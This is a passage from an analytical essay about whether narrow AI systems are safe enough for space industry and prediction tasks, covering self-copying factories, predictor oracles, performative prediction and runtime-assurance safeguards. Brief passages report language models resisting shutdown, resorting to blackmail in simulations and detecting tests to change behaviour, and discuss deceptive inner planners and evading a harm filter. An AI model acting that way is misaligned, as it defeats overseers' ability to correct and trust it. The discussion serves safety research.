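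Anthropic also imagines autonomous probes that descend through the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa or Saturn's moon Titan. Such a probe might lose contact for long periods, and stopping could be as dangerous as going on. This would be difficult to handle with a fixed repertoire. For most other exploration, narrow systems seem enough as long as engineers on Earth can deal with surprises.

### Factories that copy themselves

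Settlers would need far more equipment than explorers, and launching all of it from Earth would be very expensive. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to build most of it from local material. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a lunar factory that could copy itself, which a NASA study group designed in the summer of 1980. A "seed" of 100 tonnes would land on the Moon and spend a year unpacking. Robots would pave a platform 120 metres across, put up a roof of solar cells and dig up the surrounding soil. Other machines would extract useful elements from the soil, make them into parts and assemble the parts. From then on, the seed would produce 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

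If the total mass doubles every year, it reaches 100 × 2^*t* tonnes after *t* years, which is 102,400 tonnes after ten years and about 105 million after twenty. The study's figure for year twenty is half as large, because the factory copies nothing in its first year. The study's years are also working years, each of which takes two calendar years. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If doubling takes two years instead of one, the factory has 102,400 tonnes after twenty years, about a thousandth as much.

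The study group called self-sufficiency "closure". A factory has full closure if it can supply all the matter, energy and information it needs to copy itself. The information requirement is the one relevant to narrow AI. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper on the same design, call for a central computer that coordinates production and repairs and can respond instantly to emergencies and "other unexpected events", which would be hard for a system with a fixed repertoire. But they also describe three less demanding versions: people on Earth could control the machines directly, people on Earth could supervise a computer that does the routine work, or people could live in the factory. Freitas and Zachary concentrated on the fully automatic version because it was technically the most challenging.

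A machine needs less intelligence to copy itself than one might expect. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine in a sea of spare parts that follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part and attaches it to the machine it is building if the tape calls for it, or throws it back if not. At the end it copies the tape into the new machine and switches the machine on. It does all this "without really understanding what it is doing", as Freitas and Gilbreath put it. A lunar factory, however, also has to make the parts from soil.

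A factory that makes its own parts can also repair itself in a crude but effective way, by replacing a broken machine without finding out why it broke. This doesn't work when the design is at fault. If lunar dust ruins a certain bearing, it will ruin every replacement too, until somebody designs a better one.

People on Earth can operate machines on the Moon. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose starting with about 7.7 tonnes of simpler machines under remote control. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back, so an operator would handle a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings, and the real robot would imitate the movements. The first machines couldn't copy themselves, but they would build a cruder and heavier second generation out of poor alloys. Later generations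 would improve until the sixth could make everything locally. In a spreadsheet model, this takes about 20 years and 12 to 41 tonnes of landed hardware, and produces between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of industrial equipment, depending mostly on how fast the machines work.

The time could easily be longer. The 3D printers then on sale made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, and at that speed each generation could need ten years instead of two. Metzger and colleagues also assume that robots will progress. They grade robots by comparison with animals, using a scale from the roboticist Hans Moravec. They consider "mouse-level" robots, which learn a task from success and failure, sufficient for the lunar phase. They think people will need "human-level" robots, which can reason abstractly and cope with the unexpected, only much farther out, for example to build a laboratory on Pluto, many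 hours from help.

Perseverance already works from plans that people prepare a day at a time, so a delay of hours would probably slow a construction robot down without making its work impossible. The number of robots is a bigger problem. The fastest version of the lunar plan ends with as many as 100,000 robots, which would require six million engineers at 60 per robot. The real number would be much lower, because identical robots share most of their faults and one solution could work for thousands of them. But Metzger and colleagues also expect remote control to require a growing and expensive workforce, which is one of their reasons for wanting autonomy.

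Settlement helps the case for narrow systems because it puts people near the machines. A crew on Mars can take apart a broken pump without waiting for a signal from Earth, and narrow tools can help them design a new one. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) recommends building up lunar industry alongside a crewed outpost. It estimates that the outpost and hardware development would together cost less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries. Crews need food, air and shelter, which is much of the reason for sending robots instead, but a settlement has to provide these anyway. Narrow systems therefore look adequate for lunar industry and for places where people live, although progress may be slow. They look much less adequate for large, unattended industry in the asteroid belt.

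Closure also affects whether people could stop a growing factory. Earlier studies of space manufacturing cited by Freitas and Gilbreath found that 4–10% of the mass would still have to come from Earth. These "vitamin parts" include computer chips and ball bearings, which are light but hard to make. If they make up 4% of the mass of a factory that doubles every year, the shipments soon become enormous.

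| Years of doubling | Total mass (tonnes) | Parts from Earth in that year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200 | 64 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 2,048 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 65,536 |
| 20 | 105 million | 2.1 million |

If Earth could deliver 1,000 tonnes of these parts a year, the factory could add at most 25,000 tonnes a year and would stop doubling in the ninth year. People could halt its growth by ending the shipments, whatever software it was running.

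Metzger and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar calculations. They want the Moon to make its own chips, because within a few decades even chips would become too expensive to launch. They also warn that the first nation with a self-sufficient space industry would keep a permanent lead. The owners of a lunar factory would therefore have strong reasons to end the dependence on chips from Earth that makes it easy to stop.

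### Probes to other stars

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, since if spreading is this easy, aliens should have reached us by now. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can automate any task that can be performed. Their calculation can't show that narrow systems would be enough, because they assume that whatever AI the probes need will be available.

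In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines first take apart the planet Mercury to surround the Sun with solar collectors. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels. The power lifts material off the planet, the material becomes more collectors, and the process speeds up until Mercury is gone after 31 years. Launching all the probes would then take at most six hours of the Sun's energy. The part of each probe that copies itself, the replicator, weighs 30 grams. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne replicator from a much more cautious 1980 design.

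A probe must slow down on arrival, land on a planet or asteroid and repair any damage from the journey. It then has to extract materials from rock that nobody has examined, build collectors and launchers, pick new targets and send off the next probes. Acorns give some reason to hope that a fixed set of behaviors could do this. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still build a whole tree that makes more acorns. But acorns grow in soil and air much like those their ancestors grew in, and most still fail to become trees.

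Designers could also accept failures and send more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg already allow 40 of the fastest ones for each galaxy, because dust may destroy most of them on the way. If each probe independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one of 40 would succeed 98.5% of the time. However, if the local rock lacks something the design requires, all 40 will fail.

A probe at the nearest stars could still get help from Earth. The 500-tonne replicator would take 500 years to copy itself, which is long enough for more than fifty exchanges of messages. It could stop at each unforeseen problem and wait for an answer, provided that it lasted for centuries and somebody on Earth kept answering. A faster machine would have to stop, because a factory that doubled every year would otherwise grow more than 250-fold before the first answer arrived. Each exchange takes two centuries at a distance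 of 100 light years and about five million years at the distance of the nearest large galaxy, so a probe at either distance would have to solve its own problems or abandon its task.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a probe's programming could remain fixed forever. Because their probes fly straight to distant targets, there might be as few as two rounds of copying between the original civilisation and its last colony, which leaves little room for the aims to drift. This could keep a probe's aims the same, but it wouldn't make the probe less resourceful. If a machine does whatever works to build an industry out of unfamiliar rock, it chooses its actions for their effects, so it is an agent. Even if engineers assembled it from narrow parts, the loop of mining, building and repair might act as an agent. The probe would also need to track its own condition, and would probably break von Wendt's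 rule against combining strategic self-awareness with planning.

The alternative is to send people. A ship with several couples, life support, a library and a factory would also count as a self-copying probe, as Armstrong and Sandberg note, though it would weigh thousands of tonnes. Weight matters because the ship must carry the fuel it needs to stop. In their rocket equation, the ratio of starting mass to final mass is e^(artanh(*v*/*c*)/0.0397) for a fission engine, where *v* is the ship's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At half the speed of light the ratio is about a million, so a ship with a final mass of 1,000 tonnes would need a starting mass of a billion tonnes. At a tenth of the speed of light the ratio is about 12.5, so the same ship would start at 12,500 tonnes and reach the nearest star in a little over 40 years.

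Some of the crew could live to see the arrival, and they could make unforeseen repairs themselves with help from narrow systems. Crossing the galaxy at that speed would take their descendants about a million years. Narrow systems might therefore be enough for interstellar travel if people are aboard and accept the pace, but probably not for probes that have to build new industries on their own.

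## Does a system with no model of itself stay free of goals?

Von Wendt's confidence in systems like AlphaFold rests on a short argument about self-models. He doesn't set it out formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. To try to protect itself or gain power, a system has to represent itself as a thing in the world.
2. A narrow predictor does its job just as well without such a representation, so training won't produce one.
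3. So a narrow predictor won't try to protect itself or gain power.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies only to goals that concern the system itself. A chess engine works toward checkmate without a self-model, and a planner told to produce as much steel as possible could pursue that goal without one too. It is harder to say whether lacking a self-model would at least keep the steel planner from trying to stay switched on.

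A system with no model of itself probably wouldn't stay free of goals. Suppose the planner's model of the steelworks includes a computer in building 12 and the fact that output stops whenever that computer is off. The planner would protect the computer for the same reason it would protect a blast furnace, even if its model didn't include the fact that it runs on that computer. It would still have to represent which commands it can issue and what they lead to. One could call that a thin self-model, but every planner needs it. If it counts as a self-model, the first premise amounts to little more than the claim that a system has to be able to plan before it can plan to protect itself.

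### An oracle that doesn't represent itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019), AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes tried to design an AI around the lack of a self-model. The system would take in all the data on the internet and learn to predict hidden pieces of it. It would build a detailed model of the world in which nothing marks the system itself as special. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project was using that computer, but it would not conclude that the project was itself.

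An ordinary program would then search this model for the most probable story in which somebody cures cancer within ten years. The story might describe a scientist who combines two therapies, and people could try the combination. Byrnes thought deception and self-preservation were "completely out of the question" for such a system. But he worried that a story might leave out an important detail, such as the treatment starting a plague. He proposed asking follow-up questions, since the answers might be wrong but would not be manipulative.

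This oracle would cover medicine, politics and computing, so it would not be narrow. That makes it a cleaner test of the self-model argument than AlphaFold, which is both narrow and non-introspective.

One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone knew how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict the world better if it represents its own effects, so training might produce a self-model that its designers didn't want. Byrnes had already noticed a version of this problem. Once newspapers have reported the cancer cure, the most likely way for scientists in Mexico to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease may be to ask the oracle. The system would then have to predict its own answer. He suggested asking only for cures found by people with no access to an AI oracle.

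Another commenter objected that evolution has no model of itself either, yet it behaves as if it were preserving itself and acquiring resources. The same is true of simple organisms that evolution produced. A bacterium swims away from poison without representing itself, because bacteria that stayed put left fewer descendants. Byrnes replied that useful actions can come about in three ways. A rock does useful things no more often than chance. A population of bacteria stumbles on a useful action and then repeats it. People take the action from the start because they foresee the result. He considered only foresight unusually dangerous, and he thought a system needs a self-model to apply foresight to its own effects on the world.

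He may be right about the danger, but selection alone can produce something that looks a lot like self-preservation. A third commenter imagined many prediction projects, some of which happen to be biased in ways that keep people from shutting them down. Suppose 100 cities each run a flood predictor, and ten of the predictors exaggerate the danger. Each year, cities close 20% of the accurate predictors, because they seem to have little to report, and 5% of the alarmist ones. After ten years, about ten accurate predictors and six alarmist ones are left, raising the alarmist share from 10% to 38%. This happens even though no predictor has a self-model or a goal. Engineers who copy the code of long-running projects will spread the bias further.

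Getting from there to a catastrophe is much harder. The commenter who brought up evolution tried to describe how it could happen, using a program that only tries to fill computer memory with zeros. By chance it finds a security flaw, then the network, and ends up producing radiation that kills all life. He admitted that this "involved a lot of luck". A single program has far fewer chances before somebody notices than evolution had over billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. In a more realistic example, he recalled a program that won a contest by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same computer ran out, although it had no information about them.

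### Why the self-model was the wrong test

Byrnes dropped the requirement within about two weeks. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019), he called it "entirely unnecessary" and suspected that it would make the system worse at modelling the world, because a system benefits from knowing how it came to believe something. He instead listed other constraints, starting with the oracle only answering questions, and only about a world without AGI. Its developers should also fix all the training data and its order in advance, and stop all learning before anyone asks a question.

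These constraints address the worry that a system that learns to predict files might have a reason to get easier files, for example by threatening people until they supply nothing but zeros. Byrnes answered that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't favor this behavior. It compares each prediction with the right answer and adjusts the system so that it would have done slightly better on that answer. If the system stumbled on a way to get easier files, later adjustments would be as likely to remove it as to keep it, because the list of files is already fixed. He later added that he had become less confident of this.

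In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021), he wrote that his "first and biggest mistake" was using the term "self-awareness" at all. His new test was about why a computation happens. Every step of a program has consequences inside the program, which would be the same if the computer were sealed in a bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Some steps also have consequences outside it, for example when a person reads the output and acts on it. A system is safe in the sense he wanted if no step is more likely to happen because of its anticipated consequences outside the program.

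A system can pass this test and still have a self-model. Byrnes imagined recording a predictor's internal activity at one moment and giving it that recording to predict at the next. The predictor might learn a lot about itself this way, but it remains harmless as long as it treats its own activity as one more thing to predict and doesn't change that activity to make it easier to predict. His new test is close to asking whether the system is an agent, which seems to be the question that matters.

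The second premise, that a narrow predictor has no use for a self-model, depends on whether the predictions affect what is being predicted. AlphaFold's predictions don't change how a protein folds. A system that forecasts one company's share price is at least as narrow, but traders may read the forecast and buy, so the system will be more accurate if it models its own influence. Many other narrow systems that deal with people will also affect what they predict.

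### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), many of them at the nonprofit research organisation LawZero, give the fullest technical version of a predictor without goals in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design, the Scientist AI Predictor, would estimate the probability of almost any statement that people can write in ordinary language, mathematics or code, so it is extremely broad, like Byrnes's oracle. It would also predict how people plan and deceive, and what happens when somebody publishes its predictions. It would therefore have at least a partial self-model, and the argument for its safety depends on how developers train it.

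Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote. People write about wanting to live and getting their way, so a model that imitates them may pick up the same drives. The Scientist AI avoids this by changing the data through a process called contextualization. This process records direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as "someone claimed x", with the author, place and date. For example, a record could truthfully state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, even though the claim itself is false.

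The Predictor then has to explain why people made the claims they did. For each reported claim, training requires it to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation. If chemists in many countries report that a compound dissolves in water, the simplest explanation is that it does. If someone writes "please don't switch me off", the Predictor has to explain why a person would write that, and has no reason to write it too.

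The explanations get their probabilities from Bayes's rule. The system starts with a prior, *P*₀, which gives some probability to every possible causal model of the world and more to simpler ones. It then updates on a fixed dataset *D* of *n* records to get the posterior, *P*ₙ(*y*) = *P*₀(*y* | *D*), the probability of a statement *y* given all the records. Suppose a compound has a 20% chance of being toxic, and a laboratory would publish a warning with probability 90% if it is toxic and 10% if it isn't. After one warning, the probability of toxicity rises to 69%. After a second, independent warning, it rises to 95%. A warning from a website that warns about every compound doesn't change the probability.

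Nobody could calculate the posterior exactly for so many statements, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the network honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and not on the effects of those answers. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still give wrong answers.

### What the training leaves out

Bengio and colleagues require the training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also excludes some ordinary engineering practices, such as releasing ten versions of a flood predictor and keeping the one that led to the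 most evacuations, or even the one that was most accurate after release. Developers could still penalise the predictor for predicting a two-metre flood where the existing records show three metres, and they could ask it what would happen if they published a warning. Later results can enter a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

They also define the requirement mathematically, as a symmetry. Suppose a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at each moment. People respond to the Predictor's forecasts so that the chance of a step to the right equals whatever probability it forecasts, between one quarter and three quarters. A Predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting "probably right" whenever the marker is below 10 and "probably left" whenever it is above, and all its forecasts would be accurate. A mirror-image Predictor could steer the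 marker to −10 with equally accurate forecasts. If left and right were equally likely to begin with, consequence-invariant training has to treat these two Predictors alike.

The symmetry solves only part of the problem. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it allows a Predictor that steers toward zero, because such a Predictor is its own mirror image. They also require the symmetry only of the training and don't expect a half-trained Predictor to have it. Training could meet that requirement by being as likely to produce a Predictor that steers toward +10 as one that steers toward −10. To conclude that training will rarely produce any such Predictor, they need a second argument, about how rare dangerous Predictors are.

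They consider only harms that need many wrong answers that fit together. To escape from human oversight, for example, a system would have to get a long series of steps past a filter that checks each answer for danger, and the filter relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. The Predictor would have to underestimate the danger each time, without making so many other mistakes that training would correct it. Among all the Predictors with about the same overall error, only a small fraction should have their errors in just this pattern. Call the largest such fraction before training *R*. Training could raise the fraction, and *C* is the most it can multiply it by. The central theorem is that, at every stage of training,

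probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because the training is not aimed at producing the dangerous Predictors. It could make them more likely only if danger happened to correlate with something that training does respond to, such as accuracy.

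Bengio and colleagues use a filter for a mental-health chatbot as an example of how small *R* could be. To cause severe harm to 100 users through 100 bad replies each, the filter would have to let through 10,000 replies that it should have stopped. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. They call the figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

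This result depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose the Predictor falsely believes that a certain flattering style of reply is good for lonely people. It would then misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors have that belief, *R* is at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues would answer that training penalises false beliefs that conflict with the rest of the data, which is plausible for a belief that affects many other predictions. They also admit that their estimate of how rare harmful errors are can fail badly if training barely penalises those errors, and nobody has measured whether that is the case.

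### What the bound does not cover

The theorem follows in a few lines of algebra from the assumption that training can't greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated in practice. They propose training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar overall error. This test could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many such Predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

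They also list what they leave out. They give requirements for contextualization but no finished method for doing it. They assume that nobody has chosen the data to cause harm. The bound doesn't cover people misusing an honest Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It is relative to the posterior, so if the data contain no hint that a chemical is poisonous, a Predictor that approves it counts as safe. It applies to a single Predictor, not to several that interact or to agents that people build by connecting a Predictor to other software. Their arguments for accuracy apply in the limit of infinite data and computation.

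They report no working Predictor either. They don't want to start from an existing language model, because it would already have learned from text without contextualization, though they think experiments with one could still provide evidence. A developer would have to convert a very large part of the world's text into records and train a new model on them, and they don't estimate what this would cost.

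Like Karnofsky's tool-AGI, the proposed Predictor would have general reasoning ability without being an agent. If Bengio and colleagues are right that it would be safe, von Wendt's insistence on narrow systems is stricter than necessary.

### Could training produce a hidden planner?

Training a system to do one thing can produce a system that pursues another. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors analysed this problem in a 2019 paper, *Risks from learned optimization in advanced machine learning systems*. Gradient descent searches for a network that scores well. The network it finds may itself work by searching, which makes it an inner optimiser, and it may search for something other than what the developers wanted. In the worst case, the network has a goal about the outside world and predicts well during training only because this prevents training from changing it.

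Byrnes thought that inner optimisers were probably unavoidable in a good predictor and mostly harmless. For instance, a network might try several ways of analysing a sentence and use the one that looks best. If it uses a poor standard to choose, it makes poor predictions, and training corrects them. To become dangerous, the network would have to start choosing its computations for their effects on the outside world, and he saw nothing in training that would reward a first step towards doing so. When a language model is trained to predict the next word of an old book, no plan can change that word because it has already been written.

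A commenter on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* replied that a deceptive planner doesn't need a reward for each step. The commenter added that training tends to find simple networks, and that a general planner with some goal might be the simplest network that predicts well. Byrnes answered that a network that can't plan in the real world should be even simpler and predict equally well. They traced their disagreement to how much more a network needs in order to plan, once it can model the world and search among strategies. The commenter thought it needs almost nothing more. Byrnes thought it needs extra machinery, but he wasn't certain.

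This disagreement matters much more for broad predictors than for narrow ones. A network that predicts the next words of generals, swindlers and chess players needs to be able to work out what a planner would do, so it may already have most of what it needs to plan. AlphaFold's training data contains no planners, and it never received the information about developers that it would need to plan a deception against them. The argument that AlphaFold is safe therefore holds up fairly well against this objection, though for a different reason than the one von Wendt gave.

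Bengio and colleagues defend their broad Predictor in two ways. First, they argue that the bound covers every source of error. A hidden planner can only do harm by getting many estimates of danger wrong in a coordinated way, and Predictors that do this are rare whether or not they contain a planner. Second, the system has to support its harder predictions with explanations in plain language, and the Predictor checks each step, so a dishonest explanation should produce contradictions that training penalises. They admit that some internal states might never show up in words. Their first argument also seems to assume what the commenter denied. If a planner is a simple way to predict well, training could favour it for its simplicity, and *C* might be large even though nobody rewarded the harm.

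A broad predictor can also pass on other systems' goals without having any itself. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider how people could safely use language models that simply predict text, and find potentially fatal problems when such a model predicts what other AI systems will write. Suppose someone asks for the most likely text of a medical paper from 2040. If an AI agent will probably be the author by then, an accurate predictor writes what that agent would write, including anything meant to manipulate readers. Byrnes's rule of asking only about a world without AGI would help, as long as the predictor can model that world well enough.

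### Predictions that make themselves true

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores a different problem, in which a forecasting machine that is supposed only to be accurate ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes one of the story's warnings: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem in their 2020 paper, *Performative prediction*.

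A published forecast is consistent if it is still right after people have reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, and there can be more than one. Suppose a well-known system forecasts the chance that a bank will fail:

- If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay and the bank fails with probability 5%.
- If the forecast is 50% or more, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%.

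If the system published a forecast of 30%, it would be wrong, because the real chance would then be 5%. But a forecast of either 5% or 99% would be exactly right once published. Aiming for accuracy therefore doesn't settle which of the two to publish, and the bank's survival depends on that choice.

The problem gets worse if training rewards forecasts for being accurate after publication. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. For a correct forecast *p*, the average error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 99%. The 99% forecast, which causes the bank to fail, scores better because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival. Training on such scores would push the system toward causing bank runs even if it had no self-model and nobody had given it a goal.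 Consequence-invariant training removes this pressure because the system learns only from records that its forecasts can no longer change.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between 5% and 99% to ordinary program code outside the Predictor. This code has to follow explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the consistent forecast with the lower risk of harm. That seems reasonable for the bank, but in other cases there is no consistent forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which lowers the real chance to 20%, and crowd onto it otherwise, which raises the real chance to 80%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points, and the code would choose one that is as close as possible.

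Predictors with no model of themselves can still produce self-fulfilling prophecies. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (Maxwell, 2019) describes two predictors that have no information about themselves but receive each other's forecasts. In the bank example, suppose system A publishes a 60% chance that the bank will fail. System B accounts for the resulting panic and forecasts 99%, and A then does the same. If A had started at 40%, both would have settled on 5%. A's first forecast therefore determines which fixed point the two systems reach, and so whether the bank survives.

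Maxwell suggests asking what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast, and then asking about each action people might take. For the bank, this gives an estimate of 5% and a warning about withdrawals. The method works less well when people can't help reacting. In the traffic example, it gives an 80% chance of a jam, which stops being true when drivers hear it.

Even a system that only learns from past events can drift in this direction if training continues while people use it. Byrnes gives the example of investors who secretly watch a system's forecasts of share prices. When it forecasts a rise, they buy, and the price goes up. When it forecasts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting on falling prices. Its optimistic forecasts therefore come true more often than its pessimistic ones, and it gradually stops predicting falls. This system is narrow and has neither a goal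 nor a self-model. Byrnes's remedies are to stop the training before anyone uses the forecasts, or to tell the system when investors have acted on them. The second remedy gives the system a better model of its own influence, so here a partial self-model makes it safer.

### What language models represent about themselves

Bengio and colleagues cite several recent experiments suggesting that general language models already represent a good deal about their own situation. In 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues found that language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, either by adding random noise or by dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Developers normally use dropout only during training, so a model that detects it might be able to detect when it is being trained. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem studied how models that reason step by step detect that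 they are being tested and change their behaviour.

These findings are about information, which a model could have without any goal that uses it. Two other results come closer to goals. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail and self-preservation in simulated situations. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found in 2026 that unfinished tasks make some leading language models resist being shut down. The link to unfinished tasks suggests that the resistance may come from the task, much as the steel planner protects its computer for the sake of the steel. Another possible explanation is that the models imitate people who don't want to die, which would fit Bengio and colleagues' concern about ordinary training text.

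None of this is evidence about protein predictors. Developers train a language model on many descriptions of AI systems, including tests, shutdowns and stories about machines that rebel, and they usually train it further to describe itself and carry out tasks. A protein predictor is trained on sequences and shapes. It might carry some trace of how it was built, but nothing in its data would connect that trace to a computer, a company or an off switch.

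Unlike AlphaFold, however, many products that look narrow run on a general language model. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that further training on one narrow task can make such a model misbehave in many unrelated ways, which would be very unlikely if the training had left only a narrow system. A product made by training a general model only to review contracts may still contain everything the model learned about tests and shutdowns.

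## How could narrow systems check and limit one another?

A product built on a general language model may be harmful even if its job is narrow, but its owner can surround it with other systems that restrict what it does or check what it produces. Each safeguard needs certain inputs, a rule for when to intervene, and a fallback for when it does. Four kinds of safeguard look most useful.

| Safeguard | Inputs | When it steps in | Fallback |
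|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | A request, and a list of permissions, budgets and expiry dates | The request goes beyond the list | Refuse the request |
| Backup controller | The state of a machine and the next command | The command would leave no safe way out | Carry out a simple, safe manoeuvre instead |
| Answer checker | A precise claim and a proof of it | Any step of the proof fails | Reject the answer |
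| Harm predictor | A proposed output and its context | The output would raise the risk of harm too much | Withhold the output |

### Hard limits

Suppose an AI system orders transformers for a national power grid. The grid company lets it buy from twelve approved suppliers, gives it a budget of €2 million and ends its access on 30 June. Ordinary program code checks every order against these limits and blocks any that breaks one, and a person then has to decide. The check doesn't use the system's reasons for an order, so a persuasive explanation makes no difference to it. But the company has to keep the limits in software that the ordering system can't edit.

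Drexler considers missing information an equally firm limit. A component can't pass on what it never received, however it encodes its messages. Even a very intelligent system couldn't work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics alone. The ordering system needs voltages, prices and delivery dates, but it can't leak the control room's passwords if nobody gives it those passwords.

Drexler also expects competition to keep components focused. A company that wants to cut the cost of training and running a system will remove abilities that the job doesn't need, so stronger optimisation should make the system narrower. This argument is less convincing for a product built on a general model, because the developer has already paid for the extra abilities and other customers use them.

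Designers can also monitor which tools a system uses. If they train it with access to an efficient outside tool, training puts little pressure on it to develop the same ability internally, and each use of the tool leaves a record. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it also used services for making nerve poisons, a monitor could flag this without anyone understanding the system's internal calculations. The monitor would still need a list of suspicious services, or enough knowledge to recognise them.

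### A backup that takes over

Refusing an order for transformers does little harm, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while somebody reviews its next turn. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fighter fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program called Auto GCAS then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

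Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its altitude and satellite-derived position and compares that path with a stored terrain map, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. If a crash is likely, the system first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and hands back control. Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, presumably because pilots who have to fly low would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

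In tests that ended in 2010, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the totals as 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy plans to install it on two of its jets.

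Engineers call the general method runtime assurance. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes each command. A simpler mechanism lets the command through if it is safe and otherwise changes it. In one common version, the Simplex architecture, a backup controller takes over completely until the danger has passed.

The mechanism has to step in before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time. A state is safe only if the backup could keep the car from ever hitting the wall. If the car can brake at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from the wall, the highest safe speed is √(2*ad*). With braking of 8 metres per second squared and a wall 50 metres away, that is about 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres an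 hour. Before each command, the monitor calculates whether the car would still be below the limit afterwards. If not, it brakes instead.

For more complicated machines, nobody can write such a simple formula, so the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends in a state the machine can safely stay in. For example, a car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

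Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the work when they update that controller. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a technical standard written mainly for uncrewed aircraft, offers the method for functions that are difficult to certify in the usual way, and one of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the backup can be a neural network that nobody has verified in advance, as long as other code checks its commands while it runs. In one case study, this provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16s, although the networks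 sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The guarantee holds only if the model of the machine is accurate. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 130 metres to stop from the same speed, and it will hit the wall even though the monitor worked as designed. The method also needs a safe fallback, which some systems don't have. A grid controller can protect an overloaded line by cutting the power, but that may leave a hospital without electricity.

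A backup also covers only the dangers its designers built it to handle. Auto GCAS checks for collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft. Engineers developed a separate system for midair collisions and later combined the two, as Weber (2024) explains in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in self-driving cars. Most of their safety filters check for collisions and the edges of the road, so a command can pass those checks and still send the car towards a restricted area or leave it unable to finish its trip within its remaining budget.

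### Answers that are easier to check than to find

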